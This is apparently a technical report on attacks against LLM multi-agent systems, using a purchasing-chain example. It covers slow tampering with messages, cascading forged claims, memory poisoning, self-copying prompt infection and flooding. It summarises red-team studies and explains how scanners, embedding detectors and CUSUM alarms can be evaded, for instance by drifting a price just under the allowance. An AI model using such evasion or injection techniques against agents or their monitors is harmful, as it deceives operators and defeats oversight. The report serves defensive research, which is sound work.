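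The 2% price attack is closer to a geometric attack than to a bias attack, because the gap between the true and the false price grows from 2 to 35. In a bias attack, the reported price would be 102 every day, which would hardly affect what the company buys. A single report of 140 would be a surge attack.

Which of these works best depends on how quickly the target responds. The purchasing chain, unlike the reactor, can turn one false message into an order within two rounds, so a surge that gets past the checks may do all its damage in a day. In one reactor experiment, the plant returned to normal after the attacker had falsified a reading for 30 hours. A company can correct its price data just as easily, but it may not recover the money it has already spent.

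A slow attack also needs lasting access to the link. If the company replaces the gateway's software after a week, the attacker has altered only seven reports and the price is 15% too high. Every altered report is another chance of being caught. If there is a 1% chance each day that someone compares the price with the catalogue, the chance of a comparison within 15 days is 14%. At 5% a day, it is 54%. An attacker who has only brief access, or whose target often reads fresh data, has good reason to prefer a fast attack.

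### Many faulty messages or many faults in one

Spreading errors thinly over many messages makes each faulty message harder to notice but also less harmful. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on this trade-off in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They intercepted one agent's messages and replaced some lines with faulty ones, separately varying how many messages they altered and how many lines they changed in each.

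For this comparison, six multi-agent systems running on GPT-3.5 wrote solutions to the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows the average share of problems the systems solved.

| Messages altered | Faulty lines in each altered message | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 64.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 60.6% |
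| 40% | 20% | 52.9% |
| 60% | 20% | 47.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 53.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 53.8% |
| 100% | 20% | 39.1% |
| 100% | 40% | 29.9% |
| 100% | 60% | 22.7% |

(For the row with 100% and 20%, the study prints an average of 48.4%, but the six systems' scores average 39.1%, as another of its tables confirms.)

When the researchers altered 20% of messages and made 20% of the lines in each faulty, tripling the number of altered messages lowered performance by 13.0 points, while tripling the faulty lines per message lowered it by 6.8. They conclude that the number of faulty messages matters more than the number of faulty lines in each. But this depends on the starting point. When they altered every message, tripling the faulty lines in each lowered performance by 16.4 points.

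A fairer comparison keeps the total number of errors the same. Changing 20% of the lines in 60% of the messages makes about 12% of all lines faulty, and so does changing 60% of the lines in 20% of the messages. The systems solved 47.5% of the problems in the first case and 53.8% in the second, so the thinly spread errors did more harm. When 8% of all lines were faulty, the systems solved almost the same share of problems either way (52.9% and 53.1%). These figures weakly support the idea that spreading errors out helps the attacker.

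With errors in a fifth of the messages, three of the six systems solved more problems when the share of faulty lines in those messages rose from 40% to 60%. The researchers attribute this to agents noticing a message full of errors and asking for a correction. In one example, an injected error led another agent to request a correction, and the first agent then also fixed a mistake that was there before the injection.

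Plausible errors did more harm than obvious ones. When a fifth of the lines in every message were faulty, the systems solved 47.8% of the problems if the errors were in the syntax, and 39.1% if the code was valid but did the wrong thing. One system, Self-collaboration, ran its code through a compiler, which rejects invalid syntax. It solved 76.2% of the problems without any errors, 75.6% with syntax errors, and 40.9% with valid but wrong code. In terms of the averaging model, the compiler was an outside source of truth, but only about syntax. Similarly, a catalogue would protect the planning agent against false prices but not against false delivery times.

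Huang and colleagues didn't test how errors accumulate over long periods. No errors carried over from one programming problem to the next, so the results show only how errors combine within one short conversation. The price attack, by contrast, relies on a history that goes back days or weeks.

### Gradual attacks on single agents

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) is a set of tests for attacks that unfold over many steps. It contains 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, but it tests single agents, so it can't show whether other agents would correct an error or pass it on.

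"Objective drifting" is the closest of its five types of attack to slow degradation. The attacker places content in the web pages and search results that an agent reads, to try to change the agent's goal over up to 15 turns. A shopping agent whose user wants low prices might come to favour a particular brand. Each piece of content looks harmless on its own. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with no defence, with the user's request repeated at every turn, and with a classifier that looked for malicious instructions in what the agent read.

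| Language model | No defence | Request repeated | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2% | 69.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1 | 67.4% | 37.9% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 31.0% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 10.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, and their results are now out of date. Newer models vary too much to describe agents in general as vulnerable or resistant. GPT-5.1 gave way in almost three quarters of the cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about one in twenty.

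Repeating the user's request lowered the attacks' success rate for every language model. This fits the averaging model, in which a constant pull towards the right value limits the error. The classifier lowered the success rate even further for four of the six, apparently because the planted content still contained something that looked like an instruction. A price of 104 doesn't look like an instruction, so these results don't suggest that a classifier would have stopped the attack on the purchasing system.

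Jiang and colleagues also compared gradual and single-step attacks that tried to make an agent carry out an additional malicious task. Against GPT-5.1, a direct command succeeded in 2.1% of cases, while a series of smaller steps succeeded in 21.5%. For Gemini 3 Flash the rates were 41.0% and 43.1%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 both were zero. The gradual attacker could also adapt to the agent's replies, which the fixed command couldn't, so the number of steps alone doesn't explain the difference. In separate tests on GPT-4o and Qwen-3, though, adding turns raised the success rate more than adding attempts to improve the attacker's wording did.

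### Honest drift

Agents can also drift without an attacker. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes groups in which each agent held a numerical belief that a fixed formula updated after every message. Each language model slightly distorted the beliefs it was meant to convey, in its own way. Llama 4 Scout, for example, shifted them all downwards. When the formula only averaged beliefs, these distortions built up. The groups should have agreed on 0.50. Those using GPT-5.4 did, but GPT-5.4-mini ended at 0.44, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.15 and Llama 4 Scout at 0.01. When the formula also pulled each agent towards its initial belief, the deviation stayed small.

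If honest agents can fall from 0.50 to 0.01 just by talking to each other, an operator cannot tell from drift alone whether anyone is tampering with the messages. Slow degradation may therefore be an ordinary fault rather than an attack.

The objection is partly right. The harm is the same in both cases, and so is the first remedy, because a fresh price from the catalogue corrects the error whatever caused it. The planning agent also can't use the reports it receives to tell the cases apart. A supplier with a shortage might really raise its price by 2% a day for two weeks.

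Steady drift in one direction is only weak evidence of an attack. Independent errors tend to cancel out. If 25 agents make unrelated errors of similar size and the group weighs them equally, the typical error of the average is a fifth of a single agent's. An attacker's errors don't cancel because they all point the same way, but the same is true of errors that agents share because they run on the same language model. An operator could first run the system on questions with known answers to learn how it usually drifts. Drift in the opposite direction would then be suspicious, but an attacker who happened to push in the usual direction would be harder to notice.

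Comparing the logs from both ends of a link is more useful. The logs still match if the drift comes from a language model's built-in distortion, because an honest agent introduces that distortion between reading one message and writing the next. Distinguishing an honest agent from an attacker matters once the company has corrected the price, because only an attacker can react to the correction. Suppose the company resets the price to 100 and the planning agent reads 102 the next morning. The market agent's log for that day would show whether it sent 102, or sent 100 and the number was changed after it was sent.

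## How one false claim spreads through many agents

A rapid cascade may need only one false message, because honest agents then repeat it, whereas the attacker who raises a price by 2% a day has to alter a message every day. In the purchasing system, that one message was the forged report of a supplier's bankruptcy. This example assumes the company has since added the scheduling and finance agents.

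### From one message to several apparent sources

The planning agent reads the forged report of the supplier's bankruptcy. Nothing in its context contradicts the report, so it treats the bankruptcy as a fact. It writes its own message to the other agents, advising a move to another supplier because the current one has stopped trading. The scheduling agent postpones next week's assembly and tells the finance agent that the parts won't arrive.

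The finance agent now has two messages, from agents with different jobs, that support the same conclusion. Both trace back to one forged report, but neither mentions the report. The finance agent stops payments to the supplier and informs the planning agent, which may take this as confirmation.

Restating the claim also removes clues that it was forged. The forged report may have had an odd phrase or a wrong date, but the planning agent's message is in its usual style and under its own name. As the agents pass the claim on, they drop its source, and "the market agent reports a bankruptcy" becomes "the supplier is bankrupt".

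*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces misinformation cascades to agents treating one another's output as premises. Repetition then acts as social reinforcement, and agents store unverified claims and reuse them.

To measure a cascade, researchers have to decide when an agent has adopted a claim. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count an agent as having adopted a claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold without it. They don't count an agent that mentions the claim only to reject it. If an agent orders from a new supplier because of a false claim that the old one is bankrupt, the order counts even if it never uses the word "bankrupt". Searching the logs for that word would miss part of the cascade.

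### A branching calculation

How far a claim gets depends on how many agents receive it from each holder and how many of them accept it. If each holder forwards it to 3 others and each accepts with probability 0.6, a holder creates 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 new holders on average. After four steps, the expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + 1.8 + 1.8² + 1.8³ + 1.8⁴ ≈ 22

If each agent that holds the claim writes to only one other agent, the claim survives four steps with probability 0.6⁴, or 13%. Agents are equally likely to accept the claim in both cases.

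Individual cascades vary widely around the average of 22. There is a 6.4% chance that all three of the first recipients reject the claim, and a chance of just under 10% that the cascade eventually dies out. If the acceptance rate falls to 0.3, each holder creates only 0.9 new holders on average, and the expected total never exceeds 10. With three recipients per holder, the expected total stays limited only if the acceptance rate is below one third.

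The calculation assumes that every recipient is new. In a company with 12 agents, the total can't reach 22, and some agents soon receive the claim twice. If each copy independently had a 60% chance of convincing an agent, two copies would succeed 84% of the time and three about 94%. An agent that can't see that the copies come from one forged report may mistake them for separate evidence.

### Recovery

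So far, we have assumed that an agent never drops the claim once it accepts it. Models of infectious disease also allow for recovery, and *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied one to agents that exchange images. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, so the experiment is dated, but the formula doesn't depend on which AI model the agents use.

In each round, the simulation paired all the agents at random, with one asking a question and the other answering. If the asker carried an image designed to cause harmful output, it passed the image on with probability β. The answerer never infected the asker. Each carrier recovered with probability γ per round. If c is the share of agents that carry the image, then

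dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The image can spread only in chats where a carrier asks and a non-carrier answers, which make up c(1 − c) of all chats. This is divided by two because N agents have only N/2 chats per round. Setting the right-hand side to zero shows that the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β if β is greater than 2γ, and that the infection otherwise dies out. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, three quarters of the agents carry the image in the long run, while with γ = 0.4 none do.

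This threshold is the branching rule in another form. A carrier asks the question in half of the rounds and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so early on it creates β/(2γ) new carriers. This number is 4 in the first example and 1 in the second.

The study's best-known result is harder to reconcile with the formula. Gu and colleagues report that after the image entered one agent's memory, it reached almost all of a million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. Even if transmission always succeeded and no agent recovered, the number of carriers would grow by at most half per round on average, so a single carrier would lead to about 290,000 after 31 rounds. The simulation may have started with more than one carrier.

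In *Agent Smith*, an agent recovers by forgetting, when newer images push the harmful one out of its fixed-length album. A claim in a text message can similarly disappear when software shortens an agent's context. An agent might also recover by noticing a contradiction or looking the claim up. An agent that has only forgotten a claim can accept it again, as the formula assumes, but one that has read the supplier's latest accounts has a reason to reject it. Neither kind of recovery cancels an order that has already been sent.

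Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed in *Prompt Infection* that forgetting can stop an attack from spreading. They simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents running on GPT-4o, in which one agent started with an instruction that copied itself into conversations. Each agent retrieved only three memories at a time, chosen by importance, relevance and age. When the attack also raised its own importance score, it reached all 10 agents by turn 4.7 and all 50 by about turn 11. Without the raised score, the number of infected agents quickly fell to zero because ordinary memory retrieval left the instruction out.

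Both 2024 experiments followed content that makes agents pass it on. A false claim contains no such command and spreads only if other agents find it useful. Xie and colleagues therefore fitted a model to the spread of content through fixed topologies. Let s be the probability that an agent holds the claim. In each round it changes as follows:

s(next round) = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × [1 − product of (1 − β × s of each sender)]

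The first part covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it, where δ is the recovery rate. The second part covers agents that adopt the claim because at least one sender convinces them.

The researchers estimated β and δ from groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials per topology. They planted a meaningless codeword and counted the agents that repeated it. The estimate for β was 0.92 in a one-way chain, 0.67 in a star (a hub that exchanges messages with every other agent) and 0.37 in a complete network. The complete network's extra links make up for its low β, since an agent that receives the codeword from all four others has an 84% chance of adopting it in a single round. The recovery rate δ was close to zero in all three topologies, but agents had no reason to correct a codeword that made no claim.

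Xie and colleagues predict early growth by comparing δ with β times the spectral radius, which measures how strongly a network's links feed back on one another. For five agents, the spectral radius is 4 in a complete network, 2 in a star and 0 in a one-way chain. The test therefore predicts no growth in the chain, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. A claim can travel down the whole chain without multiplying, which is dangerous if the last agent approves payments.

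### What agents accept

Whether an agent accepts a claim depends heavily on how the claim is presented. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, using three small models that are now several generations old. They asked 1,000 factual questions and recorded how often each model gave a particular false answer after reading either that answer alone or the answer with invented evidence that the model itself could produce.

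| Model | Nothing added | False answer alone | False answer with invented evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1.5% | 47.7% | 87.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 1.4% | 75.7% | 90.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 1.0% | 96.0% | 96.7% |

In the group experiment, five agents talked for three rounds in a shared chat. The researchers had altered the model behind one agent to treat the false claim as true and argue for it. The honest agents gave the false answer more often as the number of turns increased. Some agents also stored the chat and retrieved it later, a form of memory poisoning, and the false answers continued after the conversation ended.

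Later work suggests that a bare assertion now rarely succeeds and that apparent authority matters more. Xie and colleagues inserted a single false claim into six agent frameworks and checked whether it affected the final product. The plain claim almost always failed. The main exception was MetaGPT on logic and calculation problems, where it succeeded in 46.7% of runs. When they presented the same claim as company policy, it succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI. The two studies measured different things, however, since the earlier one tested single-step question answering and this one tested multi-step projects.

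The forged bankruptcy report has this authority without any special wording because it arrives in the name of the market agent, whose job is to report such news.

Agents also resist claims that they can check for themselves. An agent can redo a sum, but it needs outside information to tell whether a supplier has gone bankrupt. In *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one of six agents running on GPT-4o-mini gave wrong answers and argued for them over ten turns. Averaged over five topologies, the honest agents' accuracy fell by 18.2% on statements of fact, 7.4% on common-sense questions and 3.2% on school mathematics.

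A similar attempt to make the agents misjudge biased statements had almost no effect. Accuracy stayed at or near 100%, and in the complete network the attacker's answers improved from 4.7% correct to 22.8%. Harmful content didn't spread either. In a test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, one normal agent surrounded by five compromised ones scored 0.097 for toxicity, while the compromised agents averaged 0.920. The models' safety training probably helped in both cases, but it doesn't protect against a false report about a supplier.

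### Where the claim enters

In a star topology, an error at the hub reaches every other agent at once. Xie and colleagues tested two frameworks with this topology, LangGraph and CrewAI. When the error started at the hub, every agent in both frameworks adopted it. When it started at an outer agent, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because the error could spread only if the hub adopted it first.

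The same researchers placed an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's standing instructions, using three or four agents in each of the six frameworks. In five frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. Several systems included a reviewer, but it didn't stop the spread. Because agents tend to follow their standing instructions, this test shows what happens after the first agent has accepted a claim, but provides little evidence about whether that agent would have accepted it from a message.

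*NetSafe* compares topologies in more detail. The table shows the honest agents' average accuracy on 153 statements of fact in the first and last of the ten turns. The final column, calculated from the layouts, gives the attacker's share of the messages an honest agent received from others, averaged over the five honest agents.

| Topology | First turn | Last turn | Attacker's share of messages |
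|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% | 84.2% | 10% |
| Complete network | 94.1% | 80.4% | 20% |
| Cycle | 93.9% | 78.2% | 20% |
| Tree | 93.9% | 75.0% | 17% |
| Star | 95.0% | 66.8% | 33% |

The attacker's position seems to explain the results better than the number of links does. Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected systems are more vulnerable, but the complete network, which has the most links, finished almost 14 points above the star. Judging by the study's centrality scores, the attacker was at one end of the chain, where it could write to only one agent, and at the hub of the star, where it could write to all five. (The star's outer agents also exchanged messages with two neighbours each.) In the complete network, the attacker could also write to everyone, but every honest agent received four honest messages alongside the false one. The attacker's share of messages fits the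 best and worst results, but not the order of the three in between.

This also helps to explain why the Agent-in-the-Middle study, which found the chain to be the most vulnerable topology on biology questions, seems to conflict with *NetSafe*. In the Agent-in-the-Middle study, the attacker controlled what the middle agent read, and only the last agent's answer counted. In *NetSafe*, messages travelled both ways along the chain, the attacker sat at one end, and the score was an average over all the honest agents. A chain protects the agents far from the attacker but leaves those just downstream with few other sources. Similarly, *Prompt Infection* found in 2024, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, that a self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the message history, because a single agent that failed to pass the attack on could stop the spread.

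Adding honest agents did not always help. With one attacker at the hub of the star network, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 71.1% when the number of honest agents rose from seven to nine.

### When later agents correct the error

Passing a claim through more agents can also improve it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked errors that models made without any attacker. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. The first agent answered a question on one of ten topics, such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. Each later agent read the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own answer.

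The researchers split every answer into individual claims and scored each claim from 0 (well supported by facts) to 1 (poorly supported). In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

The researchers also matched claims from one answer to the next. Agents corrected 35.2% of these claims, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% as unsupported as before, and made 7.3% worse. Some of the improvement came from deletion, since 11.4% of the claims disappeared. Another 3.8% had been correct until a later agent distorted or removed them. The loss of these correct claims may be why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains even as the number of unsupported claims fell.

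Part of the improvement may come from the choice of models. Judging from the reported averages, GPT-5.3 always went first in these runs, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and then LLaMA-3-70B, so the effect of an agent's position can't be separated from the effect of its model. A further test with all six orders partly separates the two. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, well below the 0.418 it averaged when it went first, so reading earlier answers seems to have helped. Chains that ended with LLaMA-3-70B did better still, at 0.263 and 0.271.

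The agents' prior knowledge probably explains why these results differ from those in the five frameworks where every agent adopted an outdated notice. All three models had learned about photosynthesis in training, so each could compare the previous answer with its own knowledge. A model can't do this with facts it didn't learn in training, such as where a company keeps its data or whether a supplier went bankrupt this morning. Jamshidi and colleagues also didn't include an attacker who would defend the false claim or repeat it after a correction.

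Correcting an error later means redoing more work. Xie and colleagues intervened at different steps in a software project and counted the rounds of work that already relied on the error. The average was 1.0 rounds for an intervention at step 2, 2.9 at step 4, and 3.9 at step 6. This count rises almost by definition, so it measures how much work someone has to redo, not how strongly agents resist correction.

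In the purchasing system, suppose the real market agent reports the next morning that the supplier is trading normally. The planning agent may accept this at once, but the finance agent has already stopped the payments and the scheduling agent has already postponed the assembly. The correction has to travel over the same links as the false report, and each agent has to recognise which of its decisions depended on that report. An agent that was advised to change suppliers, but never told that the supplier was bankrupt, might not connect the correction to its own decisions.

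### Flooding

In a cascade, the attacker sends few messages and honest agents spread the false claim by repeating it, whereas in flooding the attacker sends the messages itself. Flooding by volume does harm even if every message is true, because it uses up the receiver's attention or computing capacity.

If the planning agent needs ten seconds per message, it can handle 360 an hour. An attacker who sends 1,000 an hour creates a backlog of 640 in the first hour, and a genuine report that joins the queue then waits almost two hours. The company also pays for the model to read every message. If the software has no queue and keeps only the latest 200 messages in context, an attacker can push out a warning by sending 200 harmless ones. Forgetting ended the infection in *Prompt Infection*, but in this case it removes accurate information.

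There is little experimental evidence on attacks that overload these systems with messages. Lee and Tiwari list denial of service among the possible uses of a self-copying attack, but they tested only data theft, scams, malware and manipulated content. Ju and colleagues use "flooding" in their title to describe the spread of one agent's false beliefs, not an overload of messages.

Flooding by repetition is meant to make a claim convincing. If each copy had an independent 10% chance of persuading the reader, 22 copies would succeed about 90% of the time. The averaging model gives the same figure for 22 rounds, but here all the copies could arrive in one round. A model may recognise a repeated sentence and ignore it, so copies in different words or under different names are likely to work better, and honest agents produce such copies during a cascade.

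In an experiment, the effect of an attacker repeating a false claim can be hard to distinguish from a cascade, in which honest agents pass the claim on. In *NetSafe*, the attacker argued for its answer in every turn, and the honest agents also read one another's answers. Accuracy in the star network fell in each of the nine turns after the first. Some of that decline probably came from the attacker's repetition and some from honest agents who had adopted the claim, but the averages don't show how much came from each. Removing the attacker after the first turn would have separated the two effects.

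An attacker can also combine these patterns, for instance by starting a cascade and then flooding the link that would carry the correction. The table compares typical cases of each pattern alone.

| | Slow degradation | Rapid cascade | Flooding by volume | Flooding by repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Lasting ability to alter messages on a link | Ability to get one message accepted, preferably by an agent that writes to many others | Permission to send messages without a tight limit | Permission to send messages, preferably under several names |
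| Number of false messages | Many, each slightly wrong | One or a few; honest agents add the rest | Possibly none | Many versions of one claim |
| Time to harm | Days or weeks | A few rounds | As soon as the queue or context fills up | One round or several |
| Visible traces | A growing gap between what one agent sends and the next receives | One forged message, followed by genuine messages that rely on it | A jump in traffic, cost and delay | Many similar statements from few original sources |
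| Ease of reversal | Fresh data corrects the value, but not past decisions | Hard once agents have acted, because each dependent decision needs review | Fairly easy after blocking the sender, apart from missed deadlines | Copies are easy to delete, but conclusions drawn from them remain |

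## Why checking messages one at a time misses both patterns

One defence against poisoned messages is to inspect each one before the receiver reads it. In the purchasing system, a program could check every report sent to the planning agent and block the suspicious ones. This stops some attacks, but a report of a price 2% higher than yesterday's looks like an ordinary company message, and so does an honest agent's message about a supplier's bankruptcy.

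### Kinds of scanner

A per-message scanner accepts or rejects each message without using any earlier messages. The scanners in use differ mainly in how they classify the message.

Some message checkers apply fixed rules, such as rejecting a message that has no price field or that links to an address outside the company. Others are classifiers, small models trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Llama Guard and WildGuard are well-known examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *G-Safeguard* that these two judge only the inputs and outputs of individual agents and ignore how information moves between agents.

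An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that judges the message against written criteria. It can cope with wording nobody anticipated, but it adds a model call to every message. An embedding-based scanner turns the message into a list of numbers (its embedding) that represents its meaning, and rejects the message if its embedding is too far from those of normal messages.

Rules, classifiers and embedding-based scanners can all work well against overt instructions and abnormal content. Suppose a forged message tells the approving agent to skip its checks and pay a new account. A rule could catch the unknown account number, a classifier could catch the order to skip checks, and an embedding-based scanner could catch the unusual topic. In the AgentLAB tests, a classifier stopped most of the gradual attacks on GPT-5.1.

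### Honest and false messages with the same text

On the first day of the price attack, the planning agent reads 102 when the market agent sent 100. On another day, the market agent might actually send 102. The two messages can be identical, so a scanner that reads only the text must accept both or reject both. A larger model or more training data wouldn't change this. The scanner would need other information, such as the previous reports, the market agent's own log or the supplier's catalogue.

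If the forged bankruptcy report copies the market agent's style, an LLM judge has little reason to reject it, since suppliers do go bankrupt. The scanner also has only one chance to catch the forgery, because the later messages that spread the claim are genuine messages from honest agents. Blocking every mention of bankruptcy would also block genuine warnings.

The scanner has 15 chances in 15 days to catch the slow attack, but none of the reports contains anything suspicious. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found that tampering with messages over several rounds can succeed consistently while being harder to notice than earlier attacks.

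### False alarms outnumber real ones

Even a scanner that recognises most altered messages can flag mostly honest ones when altered messages are rare. Suppose a company's agents exchange 70,000 messages in a month and an attacker alters 70 of them. If the scanner catches 90% of the altered messages and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, it flags 63 altered messages and about 699 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
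|---|---|---|---|
| Altered messages | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Honest messages | 699 | 69,231 | 69,930 |
| All messages | 762 | 69,238 | 70,000 |

Only 63 of the 762 alarms, or 8%, are real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing the month's alarms takes about 64 hours, including 58 spent on honest messages. If the scanner blocks messages automatically, it stops 11 honest messages for every false one.

Half of the alarms would be real only if the scanner wrongly flagged just 0.09% of honest messages. The share of real alarms also falls if the attacker alters fewer messages. With 7 altered messages instead of 70, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real, even with an equally accurate scanner.

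Grouping the same alarms by link makes them much more useful. Suppose the 70,000 messages are spread evenly over 100 links and the attacker controls one of them. An honest link then produces about 7 alarms in the month, and the attacked link about 69, so someone could see which link to check without investigating all 762 alarms. But this only works if the scanner flags altered messages more often than honest ones. If it flags a false 102 no more often than an honest 102, the attacked link also produces about 7 alarms.

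### The acceptance region

Most false messages differ at least slightly from anything an honest agent might have written. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proves that a scanner based on embeddings has to accept even these messages if they are close to honest ones.

Suppose the scanner scores each message and accepts those that score zero or higher. Every honest message scores at least γ, the margin. The scores of any two messages differ by at most L times the distance between their embeddings, where L is the Lipschitz constant. By the theorem, the scanner accepts every message whose embedding is within γ/L of an honest message's embedding.

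With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 10, this distance is 0.2. If a false message is 0.15 from the nearest honest message, its score can be at most 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 lower. The honest message scores at least 2, so the false one scores at least 0.5, and the scanner accepts it. At a distance of 0.3, the false message could score as low as −1, so the scanner might reject it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

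Training against obvious attacks can make this region larger. If the false messages in the training data are very different from the honest ones, the scanner can separate them without learning exactly where honest messages end, and training tends to produce a large margin. If the margin in the example rose to 5 and the Lipschitz constant stayed at 10, the scanner would have to accept every message within 0.5 of an honest one, including the false message at 0.3. A smaller margin or a steeper score would leave less room for false messages but make the scanner more likely to reject an honest report about something new, such as the first strike at a port.

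Whether a message close to an honest one can do harm depends on the task, and the theorem doesn't show that it can. A false price can have exactly the same embedding as an honest one, while an argument for a wrong answer in biology has to differ somewhere from an argument for the right one. Zhang and colleagues found that false messages resembling honest ones got past embedding-based detectors but did less damage than overt ones. Without a defence, the overt messages reduced the accuracy of groups running on LLaMA-3.1-8B from 65.0% to 21.4% on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, and the less conspicuous ones reduced it to 38.8%.

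### Confidence as another signal

A message's text doesn't show how uncertain the language model's predictions were. Before generating each token, which is a word or part of a word, the model calculates a probability for each possible token. Entropy measures how widely these probabilities are spread. It is close to zero if one token has almost all the probability, and about 0.69 if two tokens each have half.

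Zhang and colleagues averaged the highest entropies in each message and converted the average into a confidence score that falls as entropy rises. They then either withheld low-scoring messages or attached the scores and told the receiving agents to give less weight to uncertain messages. The approach relies on earlier research in which low confidence often accompanied wrong answers.

The table shows the groups' accuracy under attack, first without a defence and then with the confidence scores. All the false messages in these tests resembled honest ones. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BBH contains harder reasoning tasks.

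| Language model | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38.8% → 52.7% | 58.6% → 77.7% | 38.3% → 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.1% → 74.9% | 80.6% → 90.5% | 80.0% → 87.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.5% → 71.9% | 84.0% → 89.6% | 58.7% → 70.0% |

Accuracy rose in all nine cases. When there was no attack, the defence lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. But on MMLU, the groups running on LLaMA-3.1-8B recovered only about half of the accuracy they had lost. All three models are small, and two date from 2024, so stronger models might give different results.

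This defence is less suited to tampering in transit. In the experiments, a compromised agent wrote the false messages itself, so the token probabilities were computed for the false text. If an attacker changes 100 to 102 on the link and leaves the market agent's confidence score attached, the planning agent receives 102 with a score computed for 100. The defence also needs access to token probabilities, which not every model provider supplies.

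### Signals that fade from round to round

Attackers become harder to detect once honest agents start repeating a false claim, because the honest agents' messages then resemble the attackers'. Zhang and colleagues measured this over three rounds with LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU. In the table, 1 apparently means that a signal separates attackers from honest agents perfectly, and 0.5 that it does no better than guessing.

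| Round | Embeddings, nothing withheld | Confidence, nothing withheld | Embeddings, low-confidence messages withheld | Confidence, low-confidence messages withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

If nobody intervened, both signals were almost useless by the third round. Withholding low-confidence messages from the start preserved much of the confidence signal, presumably because fewer honest agents repeated the false claim.

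The signals faded faster in denser networks. In random networks where each possible link had a 10% chance of existing, the signal stayed above the chosen threshold until the third round, and the attacker won 16% of the final decisions. When that chance was 70% or more, the signal was below the threshold in the first round. The attacker won 37% of the decisions at 70%, 41% at 90% and 48% in a complete network.

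The chain's attack success rate was 18%, almost as low as the sparsest network's. The chain did much worse in the Agent-in-the-Middle study, but in this experiment all the agents voted on the answer, so an attacker had to reach most of them.

A check late in a discussion may therefore have little evidence to work from, and in the purchasing chain the order may already have gone out.

### Adding up small changes

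A sequential test adds up evidence over many messages, as the alarm in the chemical reactor did, so it can catch a drift that a per-message scanner misses. One of the simplest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which engineers use in quality control. For each price report, the planning agent's software updates a running total:

new total = old total + today's price change − allowance

If the result is negative, the software sets it to zero so that a long quiet period doesn't cancel out a later rise. The allowance is the daily change the company considers normal. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a threshold.

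Suppose the allowance is 1% and the threshold is 8%. If the attacker raises the price by 2% a day, the total grows by 1% a day. After eight reports it is exactly 8%, and the ninth report triggers the alarm. By then the planning agent's price is 1.02^9 times the correct price, or 19.5% too high. The earlier 5% rule would never have triggered an alarm.

With a threshold of 4%, the alarm would go off at the fifth report, when the price is 10.4% too high. An attacker who raises the price by exactly 1% a day would double it after 70 reports without setting off the alarm at any threshold, because the allowance cancels each rise and the total stays at zero.

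Real prices also move up and down, which changes these results. Suppose the honest daily changes average zero with a standard deviation of 2%, so the allowance is half a standard deviation and the threshold is four standard deviations. Statisticians judge such a test by its average run length, which SAS, a statistical software company, defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. The average run length should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a shift.

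By default, the statistics program JMP uses the same allowance but a threshold of five standard deviations, which would be 10% here. The table compares JMP's published run lengths for CUSUM with those for a Shewhart chart, which judges each value separately, like a per-message scanner.

| Average daily rise added by the attacker | Reports until alarm, each value judged separately | Reports until alarm, CUSUM |
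|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5% | 281 | 139 |
| 1% | 155 | 38 |
| 2% | 44 | 10.4 |

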